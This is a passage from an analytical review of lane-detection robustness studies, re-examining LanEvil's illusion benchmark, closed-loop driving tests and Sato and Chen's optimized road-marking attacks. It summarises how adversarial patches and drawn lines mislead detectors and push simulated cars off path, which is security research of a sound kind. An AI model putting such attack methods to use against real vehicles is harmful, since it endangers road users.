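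If every detector's average is an unweighted mean, the overall drops shrink to 4.93 points of accuracy and 9.33 points of F1. The newer detectors, CLRNet and Laneformer, then lose more F1 (about 10.0 and 10.4 points) than LaneATT and SCNN (about 9.0 and 9.4), whereas they lose less in the published averages.

### Shadow or reflection

Zhang and colleagues name shadow as the most harmful group. The next table averages the seven detectors' results within each group.

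| Group | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, disturbed | Drop | F1, original | F1, disturbed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road damage | 80.4 | 77.8 | 2.59 | 60.9 | 57.0 | 3.92 |
| Traffic obstruction | 77.9 | 74.9 | 2.96 | 61.2 | 54.0 | 7.20 |
| Shadow | 83.8 | 76.6 | 7.20 | 66.4 | 53.6 | 12.80 |
| Reflection | 79.9 | 72.9 | 6.95 | 61.0 | 47.6 | 13.39 |

Shadow does come first by accuracy, but reflection comes first by F1. With the detectors in the same order as in the first table, the F1 drops average out as follows:

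shadow = (12.12 + 10.13 + 9.52 + 15.83 + 14.50 + 13.80 + 13.67) / 7 = 12.80

reflection = (14.41 + 10.85 + 8.81 + 17.78 + 12.24 + 15.19 + 14.42) / 7 = 13.39

Shadow causes a larger average accuracy loss than reflection only because of BezierLaneNet, which lost 9.54 points to shadow and 5.87 to reflection. SCNN also lost slightly more to shadow, but the other five detectors lost more to reflection. Without BezierLaneNet, the average loss is 7.13 points for reflection and 6.81 for shadow.

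The groups also use different roads. The shadow scenes were the easiest before the shadows were added, so the detectors had more points to lose there. As a share of the original accuracy, the two drops are nearly equal (8.6% for shadow and 8.7% for reflection). However, both kinds of lighting effect reduced accuracy more than twice as much as road damage or traffic did.

Each group average also mixes several types of illusion, so it's a poor guide to any one of them, such as railings. LanEvil's *Evaluation results of 5 LD models* gives the five older detectors' results for each of the 14 types.

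### Lost lines or false lines

A detector may mistake a tire mark or a railing's shadow for a lane line. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy and F1 but not false positive rates, so their main results don't directly show how often this happens. Comparing the two scores gives some indication.

A false extra line lowers F1 but not accuracy, while an error on a real line can lower both. Suppose a detector finds three of four equally long lines perfectly, but a cyclist makes it misplace 20% of the fourth line's points. Accuracy falls by only 5 points, but the fourth line fails the 85% test. It therefore counts as both a false positive and a false negative, and F1 drops to 0.75.

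Shadow lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, so the detectors must have missed parts of real lane lines. The shadow may have made the paint harder to see, or the detectors may have traced the shadow instead of the paint. The second error is more dangerous because the car would then follow the shadow.

F1 fell least, relative to accuracy, in the two groups that mostly imitate lines. The F1 drop was 1.5 times the accuracy drop for road damage and 1.8 times for shadow, compared with 1.9 times for reflection and 2.4 times for traffic obstruction. If imitation mainly produced extra lines, we would also expect road damage and shadow to have the highest ratios. This suggests that extra lines were not the main problem, though the evidence is indirect because the ratio also depends on how many lines were already close to the 85% limit. The high ratio for traffic obstruction fits the cyclist example, where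 covering a fairly small part of a line is enough to lose all of it.

### Is GANet fragile and SCNN robust?

Zhang and colleagues observe that GANet's accuracy fell the most, by 7.53 points, and SCNN's the least, by 4.05. They also write that GANet has the highest score on original images. That was true of the five detectors in 2024, but among the current seven, Laneformer and CLRNet score higher.

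The ranking looks different when each drop is divided by the detector's original score.

| Detector | Relative drop, accuracy | Relative drop, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 6.7% | 20.2% |
| UltraFast | 6.4% | 25.5% |
| BezierLaneNet | 7.3% | 17.6% |
| GANet | 8.5% | 17.5% |
| SCNN | 5.8% | 23.4% |
| Laneformer | 5.9% | 12.1% |
| CLRNet | 5.4% | 11.4% |

By relative F1, UltraFast and SCNN are the most fragile detectors, and GANet is better than both. (Correcting the slip in CLRNet's row raises its figure to 11.9%. Weighting the four groups equally lowers UltraFast's to 22.6%, SCNN's to 18.9% and GANet's to 14.6%, but leaves the order of all seven unchanged.)

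The reversal comes from the difference in original F1 scores. GANet started at 83.25 and lost 14.61 points, while UltraFast started at 31.65 and lost 8.08, which is fewer points but a larger share of its original score. Dividing by the original score makes little difference for accuracy, because the original accuracies only range from 69 to 90. GANet therefore still loses the largest share of its accuracy.

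SCNN's supposed robustness is weaker still. It holds for absolute accuracy, but in absolute F1, SCNN has the second-largest published drop, after GANet.

A small absolute drop isn't evidence of robustness if the detector scored low on the original images, because an illusion can't ruin a line that the detector had already missed. *CLRNet* (2022) reports F1 scores on TuSimple's highways of 87.87 for UltraFast, 95.97 for SCNN and 97.89 for CLRNet, all with the same kind of backbone as in LanEvil. These scores span 10 points, but the range on LanEvil's original images is 52 points. If UltraFast's precision and recall there are about equal, it gets roughly one line in three right before any illusion appears.

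The same thing happened in image classification. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) measured how much a network's error rate rises on disturbed images and divided that by the rise for AlexNet, an early deep network. This measure is called "relative" but still compares absolute drops in accuracy, and it made robustness appear to have declined between AlexNet and the much more accurate ResNet.

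### Does the relative drop settle it?

The relative drop is a fair comparison if an illusion makes every detector lose the same share of its correct lines. *MSC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for driving systems that combine several sensors, uses a similar measure, the share of accuracy a model keeps.

But a weak detector's correct lines may be easier to lose than a strong one's. If many of SCNN's correct lines barely pass the 85% test, a slight disturbance will make them fail it, and the relative drop still partly measures SCNN's general weakness. *Robust Onion* (2026), a study of object detectors, describes relative robustness as independent of absolute performance and then reports a linear relationship between the two. LanEvil shows a similar pattern: the three detectors with the highest original F1 also have the three lowest relative F1 drops, though GANet is only narrowly among them.

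Comparing detectors with similar original F1 scores avoids this problem. With the four groups weighted equally, GANet starts at 84.3 and loses 12.3 points, while CLRNet starts at 83.9 and loses 10.0. GANet is therefore the more fragile of the two by either absolute or relative drop. Among the weak detectors, SCNN starts at 49.9 and loses 9.4 points, while BezierLaneNet starts at 46.9 and loses 7.2, so SCNN isn't especially robust by F1 on this comparison either.

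*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) extends the idea to models with different starting scores. It defines "effective robustness" as the accuracy that a model achieves on the harder test beyond what its accuracy on the standard test would predict. A rough version for LanEvil is to fit a straight line to the seven pairs of equally weighted F1 scores:

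expected disturbed F1 = 0.93 × original F1 − 4.8

All seven detectors land within 1.4 points of this line. GANet and SCNN, which Zhang and colleagues put at opposite ends, are both below it, by 1.4 points and 1.0 point. BezierLaneNet does best, at 1.0 point above. Seven detectors are few for such a fit, and differences of a point or so could easily be noise because the images come from so few separate videos. But the original score clearly predicts most of the disturbed score. GANet's F1 with illusions (68.64) is far above SCNN's without them (49.19), so an engineer choosing between the two would have no reason to pick SCNN for its smaller drop.

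The results give little basis for ranking the five families. Four families are represented by only one detector each, and within the anchor family the relative F1 drop ranges from 11% for CLRNet to 20% for LaneATT. Network size may matter as much as family, since Zhang and colleagues report that deeper backbones tended to improve both the scores and the robustness.

### Mild and severe illusions

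The detectors' losses grew steeply with severity, which averages over all severity levels obscure. On average, the detectors lost 2.51 points of accuracy and 6.94 points of F1 at level 1, and 19.07 and 33.89 points at level 5.

The level-5 loss is hard to square with an overall average of 5.27. Suppose that each level had the same number of images and that levels 2 to 4 were no worse than level 1, which is as favorable as it could plausibly be. The average drop in accuracy would then be:

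(4 × 2.51 + 19.07) / 5 = 5.82

That is already more than the reported 5.27. The same calculation for F1 gives 12.33, compared with a reported 10.49. If the drop instead rose in even steps from level 1 to level 5, the average accuracy loss would be 10.79, about double the reported figure.

The most likely explanation is that the severe levels have fewer images. Each basic illusion has between 1 and 10 modified versions, so some can't include all five levels. For the F1 figures to agree, level 5 could make up at most 13% of the disturbed images, and less if levels 2 to 4 do more harm than level 1. Alternatively, Zhang and colleagues may have averaged the severity results over a different selection of scenes. In that case, the level-5 figure may come mostly from the most damaging types of illusion, and comparing it with level 1 would exaggerate the effect of severity.

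The headline average mostly describes mild illusions. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and text, avoids this problem by also reporting the worst drop in any condition and the share of conditions in which a model loses more than a tenth of its original score. In driving, severe cases matter more than their share of the test images suggests, because a detector that loses a third of its F1 score on a few stretches of road can be dangerous there even if its average looks fine.

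We can also use the severity figures to check the newer detectors. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues reported that the original five lost an average of 19.12 accuracy points at level 5. If both averages are plain means over detectors, Laneformer and CLRNet must have lost an average of about 18.9 points, nearly the same as the older ones. Their average F1 loss would be about 33 points. Better detectors start with higher accuracy, but on this evidence a severe illusion lowers it by about as many points.

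### Two illusions at once

Real roads can have a cracked surface and low sun at the same time. In a small pilot, Zhang and colleagues tested GANet on all six pairings of the four illusion groups, with 100 images per pairing. The table compares GANet's accuracy loss on each pairing with its loss on each illusion alone in the main test.

| Pair | Both together | First alone | Second alone |
|---|---|---|---|
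| Road damage + traffic obstruction | 8.6 | 4.01 | 4.22 |
| Road damage + shadow | 9.1 | 4.01 | 9.58 |
| Road damage + reflection | 8.3 | 4.01 | 10.02 |
| Traffic obstruction + shadow | 9.4 | 4.22 | 9.58 |
| Traffic obstruction + reflection | 8.8 | 4.22 | 10.02 |
| Shadow + reflection | 9.2 | 9.58 | 10.02 |

Pairs of illusions lowered accuracy by 8.9 points on average, compared with 7.5 for single illusions. These averages don't show that a second illusion makes things moderately worse, as Zhang and colleagues conclude, because in five of the six pairs the two illusions together did less harm than the worse one did alone. Adding a crack to a wet, shiny road presumably doesn't help a detector, so the pilot's scenes or severity levels must differ from those of the main test. GANet's accuracy on the original images was also lower in the pilot, at 81% to 83%, compared with 88% in the main test.

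Only road damage with traffic obstruction behaved as expected, with a combined loss slightly larger than the sum of the two single losses. Each pair has 100 images, probably including many consecutive frames, so this could be chance. Measuring what a second illusion adds would require testing each illusion separately on the same 100 scenes as the pair.

### The check on real photographs

Zhang and colleagues used a LaneATT model with a 34-layer backbone, trained on TuSimple, for their 1,400 real photographs of illusions. The main simulator results come from a version with an 18-layer backbone, trained on LanEvil.

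| Group | Accuracy drop, real photographs | Accuracy drop, simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Road damage | 7.48 | 2.43 |
| Traffic obstruction | 8.61 | 2.66 |
| Shadow | 13.55 | 6.59 |
| Reflection | 12.84 | 7.59 |

Shadow and reflection do more harm than road damage and traffic in the photographs, as they did in the simulator. Zhang and colleagues also say that shadow ranks first in both. That is true of the simulator average over the five detectors, but LaneATT lost more to reflection in the simulator and more to shadow in the photographs. The 0.71-point difference between shadow and reflection in the photographs is too small to show which is worse, because each group has only a few hundred photographs.

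The drops are 1.7 to 3.2 times as large as in the simulator, but real illusions aren't necessarily that much more harmful, because the normal photographs are selected frames that don't exactly match the illusion photographs. For example, a photograph with a long railing shadow was probably taken in low sun, while its normal counterpart may come from an overcast afternoon with less glare and different traffic. These differences contribute to the drop along with the illusion itself. Frames chosen by hand may also show unusually clear examples of each illusion, which would make the drops larger than on an ordinary drive.

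LanEvil reports only the drops for these photographs, not the original scores, so the relative drops are unknown. At least for shadows, true pairs with and without the shadow would be possible on a real road, because a parked car could photograph the same stretch shortly before and after a railing's shadow reaches it.

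## Driving systems and vision-language models facing the same illusions

A lower detection score is dangerous only if it makes the car steer wrongly. Checking this requires a closed-loop test, in which the system's steering changes what its camera sees next. Zhang and colleagues ran such tests on driving systems in the simulator and on two small vehicles on a tabletop road. They also showed clips of the LanEvil scenes to driving vision-language models, which use road video and text to answer questions or give driving commands.

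### From a misplaced line to a wrong turn

A lane detector has to report a false line in many consecutive images before the car drifts noticeably. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) reports that OpenPilot could change the steering angle of the test cars by at most 0.25 degrees every 10 milliseconds, or 1.25 degrees before the next camera image arrived. At 45 mph, that moves the car sideways by no more than 0.3 millimeters. Accuracy and F1 don't measure whether errors are consecutive. A detector that follows a tire mark for 40 images in a row can get the same score as one that makes 40 scattered mistakes, but the unbroken error is far more likely to take the car out of its lane.

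Sato and Chen measured how closely scores and steering are related by simulating 100 one-second drives with each of four detectors and recording the car's largest distance from the lane center. For each detector, the correlation between accuracy and this distance was between −0.57 and −0.65, meaning that the car tended to stray less in drives where accuracy was higher. Sato and Chen, however, base their warning that better scores may have made driving worse on these negative values.

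The comparison between detectors supports their doubts better. SCNN was 15 points more accurate than PolyLaneNet (93% against 78%), yet the car strayed about equally far with both, by an average of 21 centimeters with SCNN and 20 with PolyLaneNet.

LanEvil compares each detector with itself, with and without an illusion, so the relevant correlation is the one within a detector. It suggests that a lower score tends to mean worse steering. But it leaves roughly 60% to 70% of the variation in steering unexplained, and it comes from drives without illusions.

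### OpenPilot, Apollo and LMDrive in the simulator

The next table lists the closed-loop results. A dash means that Zhang and colleagues give no figure.

| System | What the figure counts | With illusions | Without illusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPilot | Frames with too much sideways deviation, road damage only | 92.31% | – |
| Apollo | Scenes in which the car stopped | 6 of 8 | – |
| LMDrive | Too much sideways deviation, unit unclear | 77.5% | 11.25% |
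| JetBot | Runs completed without a collision | 9 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| LIMO | Runs completed without a collision | 4 of 40 | 23 of 40 |

To test OpenPilot, Zhang and colleagues chose eight scenes, two from each group of illusions, and repeated each test five times. A simulated Audi started 5 to 10 meters before the illusion, with a speed limit of 45 mph. The illusion counted as successful if the car deviated sideways by more than 0.285 meters within 2.5 seconds.

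Zhang and colleagues attribute this rule to US traffic policy, but Sato and colleagues had worked out the distance from the width of a Toyota RAV4. The distance, 0.285 meters, is how far the car can drift from the middle of a narrow local lane, about 2.7 meters wide, before it touches the line. The time limit is an average driver's reaction time. In a 3.6-meter highway lane, a RAV4 that has drifted that far is still 0.45 meters from the line, so a "success" can mean that the car left its lane or only that it drove off-center.

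The 92.31% for road damage is a share of frames. It can't be a share of drives, because two scenes with five repeats each make only ten drives. A car that drifts early and stays off-center can fail in most frames of a recording, so the figure doesn't show how many drives ended badly.

The published results don't show how much of the 92.31% failure rate is due to the road damage. Zhang and colleagues describe driving the original scenes too, but neither their two papers nor the project page, *Benchmarking the Robustness of Lane Detection to Environmental Illusions*, gives OpenPilot's failure rate there. That rate may well be above zero, because cars also drift on undisturbed roads. In Sato and Chen's drives, which used OpenPilot's steering software, the average deviation after one second was 0.18 to 0.21 meters, already about two thirds of the limit.

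The starting position could add to the problem. At 45 mph, a car covers 10 meters in half a second, which leaves OpenPilot little time to settle in the lane before it reaches the illusion. OpenPilot may also have trouble with simulated roads in general, as LaneATT did when trained only on real images.

The tire-mark scene is more convincing. OpenPilot made recognition errors in nearly every frame and the car hit a wall, which ordinary wandering is unlikely to explain. The result is surprising because road damage lowered the lane detectors' accuracy less than any other group of illusions. Tire marks may have had a stronger effect here because they run along the road and can shift the detected line in the same direction in image after image. OpenPilot also has its own lane detector, which may have different weaknesses from the seven in the main test.

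Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, appears only in the 2024 study. Zhang and colleagues write that it stops when it encounters lane lines, so they counted stops instead of measuring sideways deviation. It stopped in six of eight scenes. They again give no figure for the original scenes, so Apollo might have stopped in some of them anyway. The scenes were similar to OpenPilot's, two of which had traffic obstructing the lane lines. If a pedestrian or cyclist was in the car's path, stopping was the right decision.

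LMDrive, a vision-language model that controls the car itself, exceeded the deviation limit at a rate of 77.5% with illusions and 11.25% without them. The 11.25% can't be a share of 40 drives (eight scenes with five repeats), because that would be 4.5 drives. There may have been 80 drives per condition, which would make the counts 62 and 9, or the percentages could be shares of frames, as for OpenPilot.

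The unit hardly affects the conclusion. If all eight scenes count equally, illusions must have caused failures in at least seven of them, because failing every run in six scenes would give a rate of only 75%. The 11.25% failure rate without illusions could come entirely from one difficult scene. This makes LMDrive's result the strongest of the three, though the rule penalizes any large sideways movement, including a sensible swerve around a cyclist. A sensible swerve can't explain the failure in the scene with a railing's shadow, where LMDrive hit the side of the road.

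Sato and colleagues measured deviation from the path the car took without a disturbance, so a drive without illusions would show almost no deviation. LMDrive failed in 11.25% of cases without illusions, so Zhang and colleagues probably measured from the lane center instead. Ordinary wandering would then also count toward OpenPilot's 92.31%.

### JetBot and LIMO on a tabletop road

The physical trials used tabletop copies of four LanEvil routes. Each vehicle drove each route ten times with illusions (shadows and imitation road damage) and ten times without, which provides a proper baseline.

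JetBot, a small two-wheeled robot with a camera, used LaneATT to find the lane lines and computed the lane center from them. Every half second, it decided to drive straight if the lane center was in the middle fifth of the image and to turn otherwise. It drove at 0.2 meters per second. As printed, the rule makes JetBot turn right when the lane center is on the left, which would steer it away from the lane. This is presumably a mistake in the description, since JetBot completed most of the runs that had no illusions.

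LIMO has four wheels and steers like a car. Dolphins, a driving vision-language model, generated its driving commands, and the language model LLaMA helped turn them into control signals.

| Vehicle | Condition | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 | Route 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JetBot | Without illusions | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 32 of 40 |
| JetBot | With illusions | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 9 of 40 |
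| LIMO | Without illusions | 6 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 23 of 40 |
| LIMO | With illusions | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 of 40 |

Both vehicles did much worse with illusions on every route, and differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. But the results don't separate shadows from road damage, so we can't tell which did more harm. LIMO also crashed in 17 of its 40 runs without illusions, so it was already unreliable.

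These trials show that a misleading pattern on a physical surface, seen through a real camera, can disrupt the whole process from image to wheel movement. They provide little evidence of how often this would happen in a car. JetBot could only go straight or turn, so a shift of the detected lane center from 59% to 61% of the image's width would make it turn for half a second instead of going straight. OpenPilot makes many small corrections and limits each one, so it would filter out some of the errors that made JetBot crash.

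JetBot was also much slower than a car, moving 10 centimeters in the half second between decisions, while a car at 45 mph would travel 10 meters. A car also has momentum and tires that can slip. The tabletop trials therefore can't show whether a car would drift out of its lane before the driver could react.

Sato and colleagues used a miniature road more cautiously. They printed a road at 1:12 scale, placed OpenPilot's camera over it, and used this setup only to compare the steering angle OpenPilot requested with the angle they expected. They studied the car's motion separately. If LanEvil's tabletop had the same scale, 0.2 meters per second would correspond to about 5 mph on a real road.

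There is little evidence from full-size cars. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues switched on a car's assistance system, drove through a real shadow illusion, and saw the car steer noticeably off course. The model was unreleased, and a confidentiality agreement kept them from giving details. A single demonstration confirms that such an error can happen but can't show how common it is.

### Questions about the road

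For driving vision-language models, Zhang and colleagues replaced lane coordinates with questions about short clips of six frames each. The questions cover six tasks:

- scene description, such as the weather and the condition of the road
- object recognition
- lane recognition, including markings and boundaries
- object behavior, meaning how other road users move
- motion reasoning, meaning how to interpret that movement
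- action, meaning what the car should do next

OpenAI's general vision-language model GPT-4o drafted the questions and answers from templates, and human experts reviewed and corrected them. The prompts were meant to draw attention to the possible deception, for example by asking about the lane in a scene with tire marks. The paper's counts are not quite consistent. Five question-answer pairs for each of the 1,596 clips would make 7,980, but the abstract gives 41,855 and a later passage gives 48,155. Five pairs per task for each clip would make 47,880, which is much closer to both.

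Each answer gets two scores. For the GPT score, ChatGPT rates how well the answer's meaning matches the reference answer. The language score combines standard text metrics, such as BLEU and ROUGE-L, which mostly measure word overlap with the reference. A correct answer in unusual words can therefore get a high GPT score but a low language score.

Zhang and colleagues tested four models: DriveLM, Dolphins, and two versions of OmniDrive that they call Omni-L and Omni-Q. The table shows how many points of GPT score each model lost, with the lane detectors' accuracy losses for comparison.

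| Model | Road damage | Traffic obstruction | Shadow | Reflection | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM | 1.16 | 4.24 | 0.51 | 3.41 | 2.38 |
| Dolphins | 1.29 | 1.49 | 0.34 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Omni-L | 1.11 | 3.89 | 0.78 | 3.26 | 2.26 |
| Omni-Q | 1.08 | 3.42 | 0.61 | 3.35 | 2.11 |
| Mean of the four models | 1.16 | 3.26 | 0.56 | 2.85 | 2.03 |
| Seven lane detectors (accuracy) | 2.59 | 2.96 | 7.20 | 6.95 | 5.27 |

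Traffic obstruction reduced the models' performance the most. The paper's text reports a loss of 3.51 points, but the four results average 3.26. Shadow reduced performance the least, although it had lowered the lane detectors' accuracy the most. The order isn't completely reversed, because reflection ranks second in both cases. Reflection lowered the language score the most, by an average of 1.17 points.

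The losses are small but probably not just scoring noise, because every model lost points in every group. They also grow with severity, from 1.34 points at level 1 to 9.11 at level 5. As with the lane detectors, the overall average mostly reflects mild illusions.

Zhang and colleagues call Dolphins the most robust model. Its published average loss is identical to its reflection result, probably because of a copying error. The mean loss across its four groups is 1.13 points, which is still the smallest of the four models, even relative to the original score. But Dolphins also started about 20 points below the other three, so the caution about SCNN's small drop applies here too.

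It's also unclear what data the models were fine-tuned on. Zhang and colleagues write that they used LanEvil++, but the benchmark has only a test set for vision-language models. If they trained on some of the test questions, the models could have memorized answers. The original and disturbed versions of a clip share the same questions and answers, so a memorized answer would hide the effect of an illusion.

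In the pilot with two illusions at once, DriveLM's GPT score fell by 4.1 points on average, compared with 2.3 for single illusions. Road damage and shadow together lowered the score by 4.2 points, although separately they lowered it by only 1.16 and 0.51 in the main test. Each pair had only 20 clips, so the choice of scenes could explain the difference, but the result is a reason not to assume shadows are harmless to DriveLM.

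### Why shadows cost these models so little

Zhang and colleagues suggest that vision-language models attend to different things from lane detectors. This is plausible, since a model trained to describe traffic may focus more on cars and pedestrians than on lane markings. But the scores alone can't establish this, because the two kinds of model also had different tasks.

The questions demand much less geometric precision than lane detection. If a shadow moves a detected line 30 pixels to the side, a lane detector loses every affected point. A vision-language model can make the same error and still correctly answer that the lane has a solid white line on its right. Also, only one of the six tasks is directly about lane lines. If the tasks had equal numbers of questions and shadow affected only lane recognition, an average loss of 0.56 points would mean a loss of about 3.4 points on that task.

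The shared answers may also inflate the loss from traffic. Suppose the question is whether anything is blocking the lane. The right answer is no on the original road, which has no traffic, but it may be yes after the simulator adds a cyclist. If the reference answer describes the empty road, a model loses points for correctly reporting the cyclist. Shadows and cracks change fewer of the right answers. The human reviewers may have removed questions whose answers changed, but any that remained could help explain the large loss from traffic.

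The driving tests favor the explanation based on precision. Dolphins lost only 0.34 points to shadow and 1.29 to road damage when it answered questions, but when it drove LIMO past the same two kinds of illusion, completed runs fell from 23 to 4. Zhang and colleagues report that shadows led the model to give commands that sounded sensible but were wrong for the road. LLaMA's part in the control signals and the crude tabletop setting may have worsened the results, but a model that ignored shadows and cracks shouldn't have crashed so much more often when they appeared.

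## Do the same detectors resist road markings computed to deceive them?

If detectors that cope with shadows and tire marks also coped with optimized markings, carmakers could use one test for both. The closest available comparison combines LanEvil with the 2021 study in which Sato and Chen attacked four detectors. Three of them, SCNN, UltraFast and LaneATT, are also in LanEvil, and the fourth is the curve-fitting detector PolyLaneNet.

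### A patch that looks like dirty road and a plain line

The first of Sato and Chen's optimized markings is a long gray patch that looks like dirty road. A program adjusts the patch's shades until the detector misplaces the lane lines. The program has access to the detector's internal weights in the white-box version, but only to its output in the black-box version.

The second marking is a single drawn line, which is far easier to put on a road than a patch. A search program tries different positions and widths and keeps the line that misleads the detector most. The search needs no access to the detector's weights. The idea comes from *Tricking Lane Detection*, a study of Tesla's Autopilot in which a few small stickers misled a Model S at an intersection without lane lines.

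For all four detectors, both programs average the positions of all detected lines, weighted by the detector's confidence, and try to move this average as far left or right as possible. The average normally lies near the middle of the road.

### Sixty image scenarios and forty drives

For the image test, Sato and Chen attacked each of 30 TuSimple clips once to the left and once to the right, for a total of 60 scenarios. They scored only the two lines beside the car.

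The driving test used 20 highway recordings from another dataset, comma2k19, again in both directions. A simulation shifted the recorded images to match the car's changing position, and OpenPilot's software steered. An attack succeeded if, within 2.5 seconds, the car was more than 0.735 meters from the path it had taken without the marking, so ordinary wandering didn't count.

The table gives the white-box results for the patch. The driving columns count deviations to either side.

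| Detector | Accuracy, no marking | Accuracy, drawn line | Accuracy, patch | Driving success, drawn line | Driving success, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 89% | 72% | 58% | 70% | 98% |
| UltraFast | 87% | 58% | 36% | 93% | 90% |
| LaneATT | 94% | 78% | 51% | 95% | 98% |
| PolyLaneNet | 72% | 68% | 53% | 48% | 78% |

In the images, the patch harmed every detector more than the line did. In driving, the line was about as effective as the patch against UltraFast and LaneATT. Sato and Chen suggest that LaneATT may be sensitive to drawn lines because its candidate lines are straight.

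PolyLaneNet was the hardest detector to deceive, although it was the least accurate without a deceptive marking. Testing on highways probably helped it, because highways are mostly straight and PolyLaneNet tends to predict straight lines.

The black-box patch lowered accuracy by only 3 to 7 points, but in driving it still succeeded 88% of the time against LaneATT and 75% against SCNN. The result for UltraFast is unreliable. Sato and Chen report 50% success toward the intended side but 48% toward either side, which is impossible because the second figure includes the first. A chart in the 2021 paper gives 93% instead of 48%. *WIP*, the 2022 workshop version, changes the chart to 48%, which does not resolve the contradiction.

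### Which order matches which

The next table ranks the three shared detectors by several measures. The CULane scores are for the versions of UltraFast and LaneATT that Sato and Chen attacked, which have 18 and 34 layers.

| Test | Measure | Most robust | Middle | Least robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LanEvil | Accuracy drop | SCNN (4.05) | UltraFast (4.44) | LaneATT (5.32) |
| LanEvil | F1 drop | UltraFast (8.08) | LaneATT (10.85) | SCNN (11.49) |
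| LanEvil | Relative F1 drop | LaneATT (20%) | SCNN (23%) | UltraFast (26%) |
| CULane, night | F1 | LaneATT (70.7) | SCNN (66.1) | UltraFast (62.1) |
| CULane, shadow | F1 | LaneATT (78.2) | SCNN (66.9) | UltraFast (62.8) |
| Drawn line | Driving success | SCNN (70%) | UltraFast (93%) | LaneATT (95%) |
| Drawn line | Accuracy drop | LaneATT (16) | SCNN (17) | UltraFast (29) |
| Drawn line | Relative F1 drop | LaneATT (28%) | SCNN (51%) | UltraFast (55%) |
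| Patch | Driving success | UltraFast (90%) | SCNN and LaneATT tied (98%) | – |
| Patch | Accuracy drop | SCNN (31) | LaneATT (43) | UltraFast (51) |
| Patch | Relative F1 drop | SCNN (63%) | LaneATT (67%) | UltraFast (90%) |

The detectors rank in the same order by their accuracy drops on LanEvil and by the drawn line's success in driving, with SCNN first and LaneATT last. Alone, this match would suggest that a detector that resists illusions also resists drawn lines, but the patch doesn't produce the same order in either accuracy or driving.

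Comparing the relative F1 drop in both tests seems fairer, because it uses one measure and accounts for different starting scores. For the drawn line, this also gives a perfect match, but with LaneATT as the most robust of the three detectors instead of the least.

LaneATT has the highest F1 score and UltraFast the lowest in all seven of CULane's hard subsets that have an F1. This mostly reflects the detectors' general accuracy, since LaneATT also leads on normal images. In dazzling light, however, UltraFast's F1 drops less from its normal score than SCNN's does (29.3 points versus 32.1), while LaneATT's drops least (25.7).

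UltraFast and LaneATT differ by only one drive, since 93% and 95% of 40 drives are 37 and 38 successes. SCNN leads them by nine and ten drives, a gap that is less likely to be due to chance.

The first match depends heavily on which detectors were tested on both the illusions and the drawn line. PolyLaneNet isn't in LanEvil, but BezierLaneNet, another curve-fitting detector, is. BezierLaneNet lost 5.52 points of accuracy to illusions, more than the other three detectors, while PolyLaneNet resisted the drawn line best. If the two counted as one detector, the rank correlation would fall from 1 to −0.2. This is only an illustration, since they are different networks.

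### Different roads, different order

Sato and Chen concluded from the 2021 results that accuracy and F1 don't reflect robustness in driving, since LaneATT did well in the image test and worst in the driving test. But the two tests also used different roads. TuSimple's images are typically brighter and have more contrast than those in comma2k19, and all four detectors had trained on TuSimple.

A second experiment helps distinguish between the two explanations. In 2022, Sato and Chen also ran their 100 one-second drives on comma2k19 roads with the white-box patch, and measured accuracy on the same roads.

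| Detector | Accuracy drop, TuSimple | Accuracy drop, comma2k19 | Largest deviation, comma2k19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyLaneNet | 19 points | 19 points | 0.38 m |
| SCNN | 31 points | 25 points | 0.48 m |
| UltraFast | 51 points | 32 points | 0.58 m |
| LaneATT | 43 points | 38 points | 0.72 m |

On comma2k19, the accuracy drop and the deviation rank the four detectors in the same order. LaneATT comes last by both, so its poor driving result probably has more to do with the unfamiliar roads than with a flaw in accuracy as a measure, though four detectors are too few to prove this. Accuracy is also a poor predictor of deviation in individual drives under attack. For each detector, the correlation between the two was between −0.27 and 0.08.

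The new order also matches LanEvil's accuracy drops. It adds less support than it seems to, because the detectors are the same designs trained on the same dataset, and the roads come from the same collection as in the 2021 driving test. Repeating a test on the same three detectors can show that their order is stable, but not that it would hold for other detectors.

The detectors' training also differs. Zhang and colleagues trained LanEvil's detectors from scratch on simulated roads, and their LaneATT has 18 layers instead of 34. "The same detector" therefore means the same design with different weights. The supplement to *Towards Driving Oriented Metric* (2022) shows that training can affect resistance to attack. After additional fine-tuning, the detectors generally kept the car closer to the lane center on undisturbed roads but let it stray farther under attack.

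### Lines computed for another detector

Sato and Chen also tested each detector with the lines computed for the other three. The table shows how often the car left its path.

| Line computed for | LaneATT driving | SCNN driving | UltraFast driving | PolyLaneNet driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 95% | 73% | 90% | 90% |
| SCNN | 85% | 70% | 83% | 70% |
| UltraFast | 90% | 83% | 93% | 63% |
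| PolyLaneNet | 58% | 53% | 48% | 48% |

PolyLaneNet looked robust because the search had failed to find effective lines for it. Lines computed for LaneATT pushed PolyLaneNet off its path in 90% of drives, compared with 48% for lines computed for PolyLaneNet itself. With the most effective set of lines for each detector, the attack succeeds in 83% of drives for SCNN, 90% for PolyLaneNet, 93% for UltraFast and 95% for LaneATT. The gap between the most and least robust detectors shrinks from 47 points to 12.

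On average, a line succeeded in 77% of drives against the detector it was computed for and in 74% against the others, so fitting the line to a particular detector added little. This suggests that the detectors share a tendency to accept line-shaped marks on the road as lane lines, and tire marks and railing shadows could mislead them in the same way. These similar success rates are better evidence of a link between illusions and drawn lines than any of the rankings.

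Drives with a line placed by eye would test this more directly, but Sato and Chen compared only computed markings.

The transfer results also weaken a claim in the workshop version. There, Sato and Chen note that Tesla's Model S uses a segmentation detector and OpenPilot a curve-fitting one, the two families that best resisted the drawn line, and attribute this to careful design by the companies. But lines computed for LaneATT defeated the curve-fitting detector in nine drives out of ten. OpenPilot's own detector might do better because it also uses earlier images, while the four detectors in the study process one image at a time, but it still failed in LanEvil's tire-mark scene.

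### Average case and worst case

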